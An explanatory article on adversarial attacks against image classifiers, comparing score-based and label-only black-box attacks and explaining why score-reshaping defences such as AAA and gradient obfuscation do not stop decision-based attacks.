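# Score-hiding defences, random noise and decision-based attacks on classifiers

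## Adversarial examples and what an attacker can observe

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a photograph to "cat", "dog" or "fox". Most image classifiers today are deep neural networks, and small deliberate changes to an image can make them fail badly. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, a well-known network that correctly labels a photograph of a tiger cat but can label it "bus" after slight, carefully chosen changes to the pixels. The altered image is an adversarial example, and a method for finding one is an attack. Many attacks need no knowledge of the network's inner workings. The attacker sends the network images and uses what it returns to adjust the next image.

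Some defences change what the classifier returns to an attacker. Such a defence can keep the classifier's accuracy above 80% against one attack but give no protection against another, even though the second attack uses less information.

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence called AAA, which adjusts the confidence scores that a classifier returns but leaves its labels almost unchanged. The researchers tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, against Square Attack, which uses the returned scores to decide which alterations to keep. After 2,500 queries per image, the network classified 0.09% of the test images correctly without AAA and 80.59% with it.

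*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) tested AAA against SignFlip, an attack that uses only the returned label. ResNet50 kept 20.4% accuracy with the defence and 20.5% without it, and VGG19 kept 5.7% with it and 6.4% without it. AAA therefore made almost no difference against SignFlip, though in the same study it did mislead attacks that use scores. The 80% accuracy in the other experiment can't be compared directly with the 20% here, because the two teams used different networks and settings.

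### Scores, labels and the margin

For each input x, a neural network classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that add up to 1, by the rule pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Either set of numbers can serve as the classifier's scores. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) caution in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* that the scores are very often not probabilities, although people often call them that. The predicted label is the class with the highest score, and since softmax preserves the order of the logits, both sets of numbers give the same label.

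The margin measures how securely the original class holds its place. If y is that class and f_k(x) is the score of class k, then

m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_k(x), with the maximum taken over all classes k other than y.

A positive margin m(x) means that y still has the highest score. The predicted label changes when the margin falls below zero, so the decision boundary for class y is the set of inputs where m(x) = 0.

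Suppose a three-class network receives a photograph of a cat and then two altered versions of it. The numbers are invented, and the margin is calculated from the logits.

| Image | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Softmax scores | Label | Margin of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0, 2.5, 1.0 | 0.786, 0.175, 0.039 | cat | 1.5 |
| First alteration | 3.6, 2.9, 1.0 | 0.637, 0.316, 0.047 | cat | 0.7 |
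| Second alteration | 3.1, 3.3, 1.0 | 0.427, 0.521, 0.052 | dog | −0.2 |

An attacker who reads the scores can tell that the first alteration cut the margin by more than half, so it is worth pushing further in the same direction. An attacker who reads only the label gets "cat" before and after it, and cannot tell whether the alteration helped. The second alteration crosses the decision boundary and changes the label, so both attackers can see that it worked.

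### How large a change an attacker may make

The definition must limit how much an attacker can change the input, because otherwise the attacker could replace the cat with a picture of a dog. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) requires that an adversarial example still resemble a valid input to a human. Experimenters cannot ask a human about every query, so they measure the distance from the original instead. The difference between the altered input and the original is called the perturbation, δ, and the limit on its size is the perturbation budget, ε. An input then counts as adversarial if it lies within ε of the original and receives a different label.

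*BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks, reports that most work measures the size of δ with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The 80.59% result used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows each colour value to change by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Changing every value by the full amount gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3072, about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would also allow much larger changes to a handful of pixels, so results under the two norms measure somewhat different things, even when the budgets look similar.

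Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because the classifier must assign a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. If the attacker wants a picture of a bagel to be classified as a piano, for example, the label "doughnut" counts as a failure.

### Levels of access

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient of the margin. This gradient shows how to change each pixel to reduce the margin fastest. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the nearby adversarial examples, a property called gradient obfuscation.

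Black-box attackers don't have access to the model's parameters. In a score-based attack, the attacker queries the model and reads the class scores. In a decision-based attack, also called label-only or hard-label, the attacker sees only the predicted label. Brendel and colleagues argued in 2017 that decision-based attacks should be a separate category, partly because they could withstand simple defences better than attacks that rely on gradients or scores.

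Real services return different amounts of information, between full scores and bare labels. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) described Google's Cloud Vision service, which at the time returned scores for only some of the top classes, and those scores did not add up to one. Google Photos labelled pictures without giving any scores. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, judged that most public prediction services return confidence values for the few most likely classes.

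Researchers disagree about which kind of attacker a defender should worry about. Brendel and colleagues held that real applications rarely expose their scores. Chen and colleagues argued that deployed systems must return confidence scores because users need to know when a classifier is unsure, and that attackers who have scores do not have to resort to labels. But anyone who receives the scores also has the label, and can ignore the scores if they turn out to be misleading. Ignoring scores can help even when nobody has tampered with them. Suya and colleagues compared attacks on a classifier that returned its top label and the score for that label. SignFlip, which ignored the score, mostly outperformed their own attack, which used the score and was already well ahead of the previous best for that setting. They read this as a sign that attacks for the setting were immature, which seems right,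 but it also shows that more information does not guarantee a better attack.

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and hopes that they also fool the target. Transfer attacks do not query the target, so they fall outside the comparison between score-based and decision-based attacks.

### Query budgets and accuracy

Attackers who rely on queries can usually send only a limited number. The query budget is the maximum number they may send for one input, and *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) counts an attack as failed if it finds no adversarial example within that budget. Ilyas and colleagues gave the example of Clarifai, a company that sold image recognition. It charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries to its filter for indecent images after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would have cost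 about $2,400. Providers may also limit the rate of queries, or compare each query with earlier ones and block a suspicious series. But an attacker may have an encrypted copy of the model on their own machine and be able to query it without limit.

A label gives an attacker less information per query than scores do, so attacks that see only labels need more queries. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The median attack needed 11,550 queries with all the scores, 49,624 with the top score alone and 2.7 million with only the label. At Clarifai's price, the label-only attack would cost roughly $6,500 per image. Attacks now need far fewer queries, but in 2022 Chen and colleagues still wrote that decision-based attacks needed thousands and score-based ones dozens.

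They supported this by testing RamBo, a label-only attack, on their undefended CIFAR-10 network. With 2,500 queries and an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, RamBo left accuracy at 94.10%, whereas Square Attack cut it to 0.31%. The point about how many queries label-only attacks need is fair, but an attack that barely lowers an undefended network's accuracy cannot show whether a defence works. The result also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. When Chen and colleagues raised it to 2.5, RamBo cut accuracy to 10.38% with the same number of queries.

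These experiments report two kinds of percentage. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right, that is, the share for which the true class has a positive margin. Accuracy under attack is the share it still gets right after the attack has used its query budget. The clean accuracy from which an attack starts varies between papers. Chen and colleagues attacked the full CIFAR-10 test set, on which their defended network had a clean accuracy of 94.84%. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, chose 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the undefended network classified correctly, so their figures start from 100%. A classifier with random noise in it may give the same image different labels on different queries, so Nguyen and colleagues count an attack on such a classifier as successful only if the average output over the noise gives the wrong label.

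### Where a defence can act

A defender can intervene during training, inside the finished model, on the input before the model processes it, or on the output afterwards.

Adversarial training, the best-known intervention in training, teaches the network to correctly label adversarial examples generated while it is learning. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, it kept 67.44% accuracy under Square Attack on CIFAR-10 but lowered clean accuracy from 94.78% to 87.02%. It also takes several times the usual computation.

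The other three places suit a defender who does not want to retrain their network. The feature noise defence that Nguyen and colleagues propose adds fresh random noise to a hidden layer on every query. An input noise defence adds noise to the image before classification. Noise in either place can push an image across the decision boundary, so it sometimes changes the label that an honest user receives. When Fu and colleagues added noise to the inputs of a WideResNet-50 network, its accuracy on their 1,000 photographs fell from 100% to 97.4% with a noise size of 0.01, and to 95.8% with 0.02.

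Output defences avoid this drawback because they act after the network has assigned a label. Fu and colleagues describe the difference between input and output defences as one of order. An input defence T changes the image x before the network computes the margin, so the attacker observes m(T(x)), the true margin of the changed image, whereas an output defence D acts on the margin afterwards, so the attacker observes D(m(x)), an altered version of the true margin. A score-reshaping defence is an output defence that alters the scores but keeps the predicted label.

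The cat photograph shows how such a defence affects an attacker. The linear version of AAA divides the range of margins into intervals, 6 units wide in the published settings, and reflects each margin about the middle of its interval. The numbers here omit a second adjustment, which changes them slightly to make the confidence figures more accurate for users. The original image has a true margin of 1.5, and AAA reports 4.5. The first alteration has a true margin of 0.7, and AAA reports 5.3. An attacker who reads the scores discards this alteration because it seems to have moved the image away from the boundary, when it actually moved it closer. The defended network still labels the second alteration "dog", as the undefended network would.

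Chen and colleagues state that AAA is "not applicable" to decision-based attacks, because it has a negligible effect on the decision boundary. Fu and colleagues, whose defence also reshapes the scores, write that in label-only settings it "neither helps nor harms defense". An attacker who reads only the labels gets the same answers whether or not either defence is running.

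## How score-based and decision-based attacks search

Black-box attackers cannot compute the gradient of the margin, so they must use queries to find which changes bring the image closer to the decision boundary.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

Let f(x) be a number that the attacker computes from the scores and wants to lower, such as the margin of the original class. The attacker picks a random direction u, moves the image a short way along it and queries the model again. The finite-difference estimator turns the two results into an estimate of the gradient:

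ĝ = [f(x + μu) − f(x)] u / μ

The entries of u are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the probe size μ is the standard deviation of the change to each colour value. Suppose μ = 0.01 and the margin is 1.50 at x and 1.48 at the probe. The bracket is −0.02, and dividing it by μ gives −2, so the estimate is −2u. To lower the margin, the attacker moves in the direction opposite to the estimate, which here is along u.

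A single probe measures the slope along only one line. For small μ, the bracket is close to μ(∇f · u), where ∇f is the true gradient, so the estimate is close to (∇f · u)u. The average of (∇f · u)u over many random directions equals ∇f, because the entries of u are independent and have variance 1. The attacker therefore averages the estimates from many probes.

Ilyas and colleagues did this with NES (natural evolution strategies), an existing optimisation method, and noted that their version amounts to finite differences along random Gaussian directions. For each direction u, NES probes x + μu and x − μu, then averages [f(x + μu) − f(x − μu)] u / 2μ over the pairs. Pairing cancels most of the error caused by the curvature of f, which is nearly the same on both sides. The attacker then moves every colour value up or down by a fixed amount, according to the sign of the estimate, and clips the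 result to the perturbation budget. With 10,000 queries and 50 per estimate, for example, the attacker can take 200 such steps.

*ZOO* (zeroth-order optimisation; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tests one colour value of one pixel at a time. It estimates the slope for value i as [f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h, where eᵢ is 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and h is 0.0001. This takes two queries per value. Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, takes images with 268,203 values, so one full gradient would take 536,406 queries. ZOO avoids this by picking one value or a small batch at random and updating it straight away. For large images the attacker can also start with a coarse perturbation, for example 32 × 32 pixels enlarged to full size, and refine it later.

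In untargeted attacks, ZOO lowers the original class's log-probability minus the highest log-probability among the other classes. The researchers found the logarithm essential, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. Under softmax, log pᵢ − log pⱼ equals the difference in logits, zᵢ − zⱼ, so the quantity ZOO lowers is the logit margin. An attacker who receives precise probabilities can therefore calculate this margin without seeing the logits.

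### Keeping the changes that lower the margin

Random search is a simpler method in which the attacker makes a random change, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the margin falls. The attacker uses the scores only to check whether the margin fell, so a drop of 0.5 and a drop of 0.001 lead to the same decision.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) applies this rule to square patches. In the ℓ∞ version, the attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each stripe's colour values by the full budget ε. In each iteration, the attacker picks a square at a random position and, for each of the three colour channels, sets the whole square to ε above or ε below the original image. The attacker keeps the square if the margin is lower than the best so far. Apart from clipping at the limits of the colour scale, every value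 differs from the original by ε, so the attacker doesn't use queries to test smaller changes.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With 10,000 iterations, their area halves eight times, first at iteration 10 and last at iteration 8,000. If the first square covers 4% of a 224 × 224 photograph, it is 45 pixels wide, and the last ones are 3 pixels wide. The researchers prove that a variant of the attack converges, but one of the proof's assumptions does not directly hold for the square updates, so the evidence for the attack itself is mainly experimental.

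*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, which takes its directions from a fixed set. The attacker adds a step along one direction and keeps it if the probability of the original class falls. Otherwise the attacker tries subtracting the step, and drops the direction if that fails too. An update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. The directions are perpendicular and the attacker uses each only once, so later steps cannot undo earlier ones. This also means that T steps of size s give a perturbation of ℓ2 length at most s√T. With the step size of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, 100 steps give a length of at most 2.

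The choice of directions affects how many queries an attack needs and how often it fails. Adding or subtracting the step lowered the probability for 73% of directions when each direction was one colour value of one pixel, and for 98% when each was a smooth wave pattern across the image. In untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the median number of queries was 944 with single pixels and 582 with smooth patterns, but the smooth patterns failed on more images.

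SimBA tries to lower the probability of the original class, which can fall even when the logit margin rises. The cat photograph has logits of 4.0 for "cat", 2.5 for "dog" and 1.0 for "fox". If a change moves the dog logit to 2.3 and the fox logit to 2.2, the probability of "cat" falls from 0.786 to 0.742, so SimBA keeps the change. But the logit margin rises from 1.5 to 1.7, so Square Attack would reject the change if it computed the margin from the logits.

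*BlackboxBench* lists both SimBA and Square Attack as random search methods. SignHunter is harder to classify because it uses the same keep-or-discard rule, but in a fixed order and to estimate the signs of the gradient. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) fix how far each colour value moves and search only for the sign of each change, up or down. The attacker starts with random signs and flips all of them, then the first half, the second half, each quarter and so on down to single values. They keep a flip if it raises the model's loss, a number computed from the scores that grows as the classifier does worse on the original class.

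A complete pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,191 flips. If the step is small enough for finite differences to be accurate, the resulting attack is at least as effective as FGSM, a white-box attack that moves every value one step according to the sign of the true gradient. SignHunter usually succeeds much earlier, because an attacker doesn't need every sign. In tests on three networks, about 70% of images were misclassified when the signs were correct for only the 30% of values with the largest gradients.

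### Starting on the wrong side of the boundary

Neither approach works directly on labels, because a small step usually doesn't change the label. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that label-only attacks must therefore search a narrow region around the boundary.

An attacker who sees only labels can build a score from them. In their label-only attack, Ilyas and colleagues add random noise to copies of an image and query the model with each copy. When the model returns a single label, the score is in effect the share of copies that receive the target label. This score changes gradually near the boundary, so the attacker can use NES to estimate its gradient. Each value of the score takes many queries and each gradient estimate takes many values, which helps explain why the attack needed millions of queries.

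Most decision-based attacks instead start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and work back towards the original. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues does this as follows:

1. The attacker finds a starting image. For an untargeted attack, they draw random pixel values until the label differs from the original. For a targeted attack, they take any image that the classifier assigns to the target class.
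2. They take a small random step sideways, so that the distance to the original stays the same, and query the model.
3. If the label is still wrong, they take a small step towards the original and query again. If the label is wrong there too, they continue from the new image. If either query returns the original label, they go back to the previous image.
4. They adjust both step sizes as they go. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much for steps of that length, and the attacker shortens them. They also shorten the inward steps if too many of those fail.

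Repeating steps 2 to 4 moves the image along the boundary and closer to the original. The attack has converged when the inward steps have shrunk almost to zero.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) point out in *HopSkipJumpAttack* that the Boundary Attack discards every step that returns the original label, although such a step also shows where the boundary lies.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

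The later attacks OPT, Sign-OPT and RayS search over directions from the original image. For a direction d, let g(d) be the distance from x to the nearest point along d where the label changes:

g(d) = min { r > 0 : the label of x + r d/‖d‖ is not y }

Dividing d by its length ‖d‖ makes r a Euclidean distance. The closest adversarial example lies in the direction that makes g(d) smallest. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) introduced this formulation in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*. They note that g(d) is usually continuous, even though the label jumps from one class to another. Turning the direction slightly therefore usually changes the distance only slightly, so an attacker can improve the direction in small steps.

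The model does not return g(d), but the attacker can measure it by bisection. Suppose a misclassified image lies at a distance of 8 from the original and, unknown to the attacker, the boundary crosses the line between them at 3.3. The attacker queries the midpoint, at 4, and gets the wrong label, so the boundary lies between 0 and 4. The next midpoint, at 2, gets the original label, which leaves 2 to 4. Queries at 3, 3.5 and 3.25 narrow the interval to 3.25–3.5.

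Each query halves the interval. After ten queries its width is 8/2¹⁰, or about 0.008, which locates the boundary to within 0.01. The attacker keeps the far end, about 3.305, because that image is misclassified. In general, narrowing a segment of length L to a width of t takes log₂(L/t) queries, rounded up.

If the line crosses the boundary several times, bisection may not find the nearest crossing. For the first measurement, Cheng, Le and colleagues therefore move outwards from the original in small equal steps until the label changes, then bisect only the last step. Later directions differ only slightly from earlier ones, so the attacker can start at the previous distance and move in or out by 1% at a time until the label changes. If the previous distance was 3.30 and the boundary is now at 3.32, the queries at 3.30 and 3.333 enclose it, and halving that interval twice narrows it to less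 than 0.01.

### Descending on the distance

Cheng, Le and colleagues built the OPT attack on this idea. It applies the finite-difference estimator to the distance g(d) instead of a score. The attacker turns the direction slightly, from d to d + βu, measures both distances, and computes [g(d + βu) − g(d)] u / β. The attacker then averages 20 of these estimates and turns d to shorten the distance. On CIFAR-10, OPT reached an average ℓ2 distance of 0.163 after about 77,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack took about 124,000 queries to reach 0.158.

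OPT uses most of its queries for bisection. With β at 0.005, the two distances differ very little, so the attacker must measure both precisely. In *Sign-OPT*, Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) estimated that each measurement takes tens of queries, and they replaced most of the measurements with a single query each.

Suppose the boundary lies at distance 3.3 along direction d. The attacker turns the direction slightly and queries the point at distance 3.3 along the new one. If the label there differs from the original, the boundary is closer in the new direction, because the line from the original image to that point must cross it on the way. If the label is unchanged, the boundary is presumably further away, though the line could have left the region of the original class and re-entered it before 3.3.

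Each query thus gives the sign of g(d + βu) − g(d) but not its size. Sign-OPT multiplies each random direction by its sign, averages the results, moves d in the opposite direction to the average, and then measures g(d) again. In the researchers' experiments, it needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the best earlier attacks. Testing many more changes of direction evidently helped more than knowing how much each one shortened the distance.

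### Finding which way the boundary faces

An untargeted HopSkipJump attack starts by mixing more and more noise into the original image until the label changes, and a targeted one starts from an image of the target class. In each round, the attacker bisects between the current image and the original to get close to the decision boundary, estimates the boundary's normal (the direction perpendicular to it) there, and steps along the normal into the misclassified region. If the step lands back on the original label, they halve the step until the label is wrong again. The next round's bisection moves the image back towards the original, usually to a boundary point closer than the last one.

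To estimate the normal, the attacker sends B probes x + μu_b, where each u_b is a random direction of length 1, so μ is here the length of the whole step. A probe gets the value φ_b = +1 if its label is wrong and −1 if it is the original label. The estimate is

v = (1/B) Σ φ_b u_b

In a two-dimensional example, the boundary is a vertical line and the misclassified region lies to its right, so the true normal is (1, 0). Probes along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) return a wrong label, and probes along (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6) return the original label. Adding the first two directions, subtracting the other two and dividing by four gives (0.7, −0.1), which is about 8 degrees off the true normal. Real images have thousands of dimensions and need more probes, so HopSkipJump sends 100 in the first round and increases the number in proportion to the square root of the round number. It also subtracts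 the average φ_b from each φ_b, which makes the estimate steadier when most of the probes fall on one side of the boundary.

Probes that are too long bias the estimate because the boundary curves within their reach. If they are too short, nearly all of them fall on the same side of the boundary, because bisection never places the image exactly on it. HopSkipJump shortens the probes as the attack gets closer to the original image, setting their length to the current distance from the original divided by n, the number of values in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, where n is 3,072, the length is about 0.0026 at a distance of 8 and 0.0003 at a distance of 1.

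A random direction in n dimensions has a component of roughly 1/√n along any given line, so at a distance of 8 a typical probe moves only about 0.00005 towards or away from the boundary. The bisection has to be equally precise. For ℓ2 attacks, HopSkipJump stops it at n^(−3/2) times the distance, which is also about 0.00005 here, and reaching that precision takes 18 queries. Because these movements are so small, even slight random noise in the model can change many of the labels.

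On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 distance of 0.56 within 1,000 queries, compared with 2.07 for OPT and 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. Its advantage was smaller at 20,000 queries, where the median was 0.13 for HopSkipJump, 0.29 for OPT and 0.27 for the Boundary Attack.

### Searching labels without estimating a gradient

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) measures the distance to the boundary but does not estimate how that distance changes with direction. It searches only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1, because successful ℓ∞ attacks tend to change every value by the full amount. A direction with n entries then has length √n, so moving a distance g(d) along direction d changes each value by g(d)/√n.

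In RayS, the attacker starts with +1 everywhere and flips the signs of the whole image, then of each half, each quarter and so on. After each flip, they send one query at the shortest distance found so far. If the label there is the original one, they undo the flip without measuring its distance. If the label is wrong, they keep the flip and bisect to find the new, shorter distance. RayS flips signs in a similar order to SignHunter, but compares distances to the boundary instead of losses. The one-query check is the same test that Sign-OPT uses to obtain a sign, and RayS saves queries mostly by skipping the bisection when a flip fails this check.

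SignFlip searches without measuring distances along a line. According to *RobustBlack* (2024), the attacker starts with a misclassified image, shrinks the perturbation by projecting it onto a smaller ℓ∞ limit, and flips the signs of a few randomly chosen entries. The attacker then checks the label to see whether the altered image is still adversarial. Flipping signs suits the ℓ∞ norm, where the signs matter most, but SignFlip may do less well under the ℓ2 norm and depends on a good starting image.

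### What a label-only attack estimates

Gradient estimation does not distinguish score-based attacks from decision-based ones. Square Attack and SimBA use scores without estimating a gradient, while OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump estimate a direction from labels alone. Brendel and colleagues wrote in 2017 that score-based attacks use predictions to estimate the gradient numerically, which fitted the attacks they were considering.

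That direction describes the geometry of the boundary. OPT and Sign-OPT estimate how the distance g(d) changes with the direction d, and HopSkipJump estimates the normal to the boundary. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, calls HopSkipJump's estimate "the gradient of the decision boundary". This is imprecise, because the boundary is a set of points and only a function has a gradient.

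The normal still lies along the same line as the gradient of the true margin, because that margin is zero everywhere on the boundary. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that, at a boundary point where the margin is smooth, the expected estimate approaches this line as the probes shrink. HopSkipJump can therefore recover the direction of the true margin's gradient, but not its steepness, without reading the scores that the model returns. If a provider tripled every logit, a finite-difference estimate of the logit margin's gradient would also triple, but the labels, g(d) and the normal would stay the same.

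| Attack | What the attacker reads | What they compare | What they do with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | The score at two opposite probes | Estimate the gradient of the score |
| ZOO | Scores | The log-probability margin with one colour value raised and lowered | Estimate the slope for that value |
| Square Attack | Scores | The margin with a new square and the lowest margin so far | Keep or discard the square |
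| SimBA | Probability of the original class | The probability before and after a step | Keep the step, reverse it or drop the direction |
| SignHunter | Loss computed from the scores | The loss after flipping a block of signs and the highest loss so far | Keep or undo the flip |
| Boundary Attack | Label | The label after each small step and the original label | Continue from the new image or go back |
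| OPT | Label | g(d) in two nearby directions, measured by bisection | Estimate how g(d) changes |
| Sign-OPT | Label | The label at the old distance in a new direction and the original label | Estimate a direction that shortens g(d) |
| HopSkipJump | Label | The labels of many probes around a boundary point | Estimate the boundary's normal |
| RayS | Label | The label at the shortest known distance after a sign flip and the original label | Bisect or undo the flip |
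| SignFlip | Label | The label after shrinking the perturbation and flipping signs, and the original label | Look for a smaller perturbation that still changes the label |

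## Theory: why hidden gradients and reshaped scores do not stop label-only attacks

A label-only attacker chooses each query based on the labels that earlier queries returned. If a defence changes the scores but not the labels, the attacker sees the same labels as it would without the defence. A short proof makes this argument precise and covers every label-only attack described above, whether or not the attack estimates a direction.

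### The same labels lead to the same attack

Let c(x) and c′(x) be the labels that the undefended and defended classifiers return for an input x, and suppose that c′(x) = c(x) for every x. A decision-based attack is a rule for choosing the next query. The rule may use the original image, the labels received so far and random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Suppose we run the same attack against both classifiers, with the same image and seed.

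1. The opening query depends only on the image and the seed, so it is the same in both runs.
2. Suppose the queries up to number t are the same in both runs. The two classifiers give them the same labels, so the attacker has the same information in both runs, and the rule picks the same query t + 1.
3. All the queries therefore match until the budget runs out. The attacker computes the final image from the same information, so it also matches, and both classifiers give it the same label.

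The attack succeeds against both classifiers or against neither, so accuracy under attack is the same for any query budget and any limit on the perturbation. If the runs use different seeds, the chance of success is the same but the results can differ by luck, which is a likely reason for the small differences that Nguyen and colleagues found under SignFlip with and without AAA. Knowing about the defence doesn't help the attacker, because there is nothing to adapt to.

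*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves a similar result for FAB, a white-box attack. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, leaves FAB's output unchanged. Label-only attacks are unaffected by any change to the scores that leaves the same class with the highest score.

The argument also limits what such a defence can do against an attacker who does receive scores, since that attacker can ignore them. For a fixed query budget, compare the strongest attack that may read the scores with the strongest that reads only labels:

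accuracy(defended, scores) ≤ accuracy(defended, labels) = accuracy(undefended, labels)

The inequality holds because an attacker who has scores can also use any label-only attack. So at best, reshaping the scores forces the attacker to make as many queries as a label-only attack needs against an undefended network. This may be useful, because label-only attacks usually need more queries.

Whether a label-only attack does better against AAA than a score-based one depends on the perturbation budget. Chen and colleagues report that with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 and 2,500 queries, their defended CIFAR-10 network kept 63.46% accuracy under the score-based Square Attack. They did not run the label-only RamBo against AAA, but it cut the undefended network's accuracy to 10.38%, and the result against AAA should be close to that because AAA hardly changes the labels. At a budget of 1.5, RamBo barely lowered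 the undefended network's accuracy, while Square Attack cut the defended network's to 82.38%, so the misleading scores were still more useful to the attacker than the labels RamBo used.

### Hiding the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three forms of gradient obfuscation.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step that has no usable slope or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, so the slope between them is zero. Just above 0.7, another digit jumps to 1, and there is no slope at the jump.

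Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the network or in the input preprocessing. One defence resizes each image to a random size and pads it with zeros at random, so a gradient computed for one random size and padding may be wrong for the next.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in very long computations. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to search for a more probable image near each input, and then classifies the result. To differentiate through this process, the attacker multiplies many slopes together. A hundred slopes of 0.5 give about 8 × 10⁻³¹ and a hundred slopes of 1.5 give about 4 × 10¹⁷, and gradients that small or that large are useless for choosing a step.

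Hiding gradients or reshaping scores does not necessarily remove adversarial examples. A label-only attacker can still find two nearby images with different labels and bisect between them, however rough or flat the function is. Athalye and colleagues therefore treat it as a warning sign if black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker has everything a black-box attacker has, so a worse result means the gradient search has failed. It is equally suspicious if random sampling near an image finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed.

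The simplest way to hide a gradient is to multiply all the logits by a constant s, which leaves every label the same. White-box attackers often try to raise the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the softmax probability of the original class. If the provider scales the logits, the slope of this loss with respect to the original logit of that class is −s(1 − p). The cat photograph from earlier, with logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, gives these values:

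| Scale s | Softmax scores (cat, dog, fox) | Slope of the loss for the "cat" logit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.384, 0.331, 0.285 | −0.062 | cat |
| 1 | 0.786, 0.175, 0.039 | −0.214 | cat |
| 10 | 0.9999997, 3 × 10⁻⁷, 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | −3 × 10⁻⁶ | cat |
| 100 | 1, 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶, 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ | −7 × 10⁻⁶⁴ | cat |

Standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a number as small as 7 × 10⁻⁶⁴, so at a scale of 100 the computer rounds the slope to zero. This leaves the attacker with no direction to follow, but the network is no more robust than before.

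A network can hide its gradient without anyone intending it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every colour value. PGD (projected gradient descent), the usual white-box attack, failed until the researchers divided the logits by a constant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) also recovers a usable gradient from a defended network, by multiplying its logits by a constant.

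Scaling can also hide changes in the score from a score-based attacker. If a service rounds its probabilities to two decimals, a scale of 10 makes "cat" score 1.00 for both the original photograph and the first altered version, whose margin before scaling is only 0.7. Square Attack could not detect that the alteration had helped. HopSkipJump would send the same queries at any scale because it uses only the predicted label, which scaling does not change.

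### How AAA reverses the margin

AAA gives the attacker a wrong slope instead of only hiding the true one. The defender does not know a query's true label, so AAA alters the gap between the two highest logits. This gap equals the margin m as long as the classifier still predicts the original label.

AAA divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ. The middle of the interval that contains m is

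A = (⌊m/τ⌋ + ½) τ,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The linear version then aims to show the attacker the margin

m_shown = A − α(m − A).

The constant α sets the strength of the reversal. Chen and colleagues use α = 1, which makes the formula 2A − m, the reflection applied earlier to the cat photograph. With τ = 6, a true margin m between 0 and 6 is displayed as 6 − m. As an attacker lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 and then to 1, the displayed margin rises from 1 to 2 and then to 5, while the label stays the same. A score-based attacker who keeps only changes that lower the displayed margin would reject both steps.

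The intervals also trap the attacker. A true margin of 6.1 appears as 11.9, and one of 5.9 appears as 0.1, so an attacker who crosses from one to the other sees a large improvement and keeps the change. After that, they accept only changes that bring the apparent margin below 0.1. Such a change either raises the true margin to between 5.9 and 6, which moves them further from success, or changes the image's label. To succeed, they must remove the whole remaining margin in one step.

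AAA still has to return a full set of scores with the desired gap. It starts from the original logits and adjusts them in 100 small steps to minimise

|gap − m_shown| + β |confidence − target confidence|.

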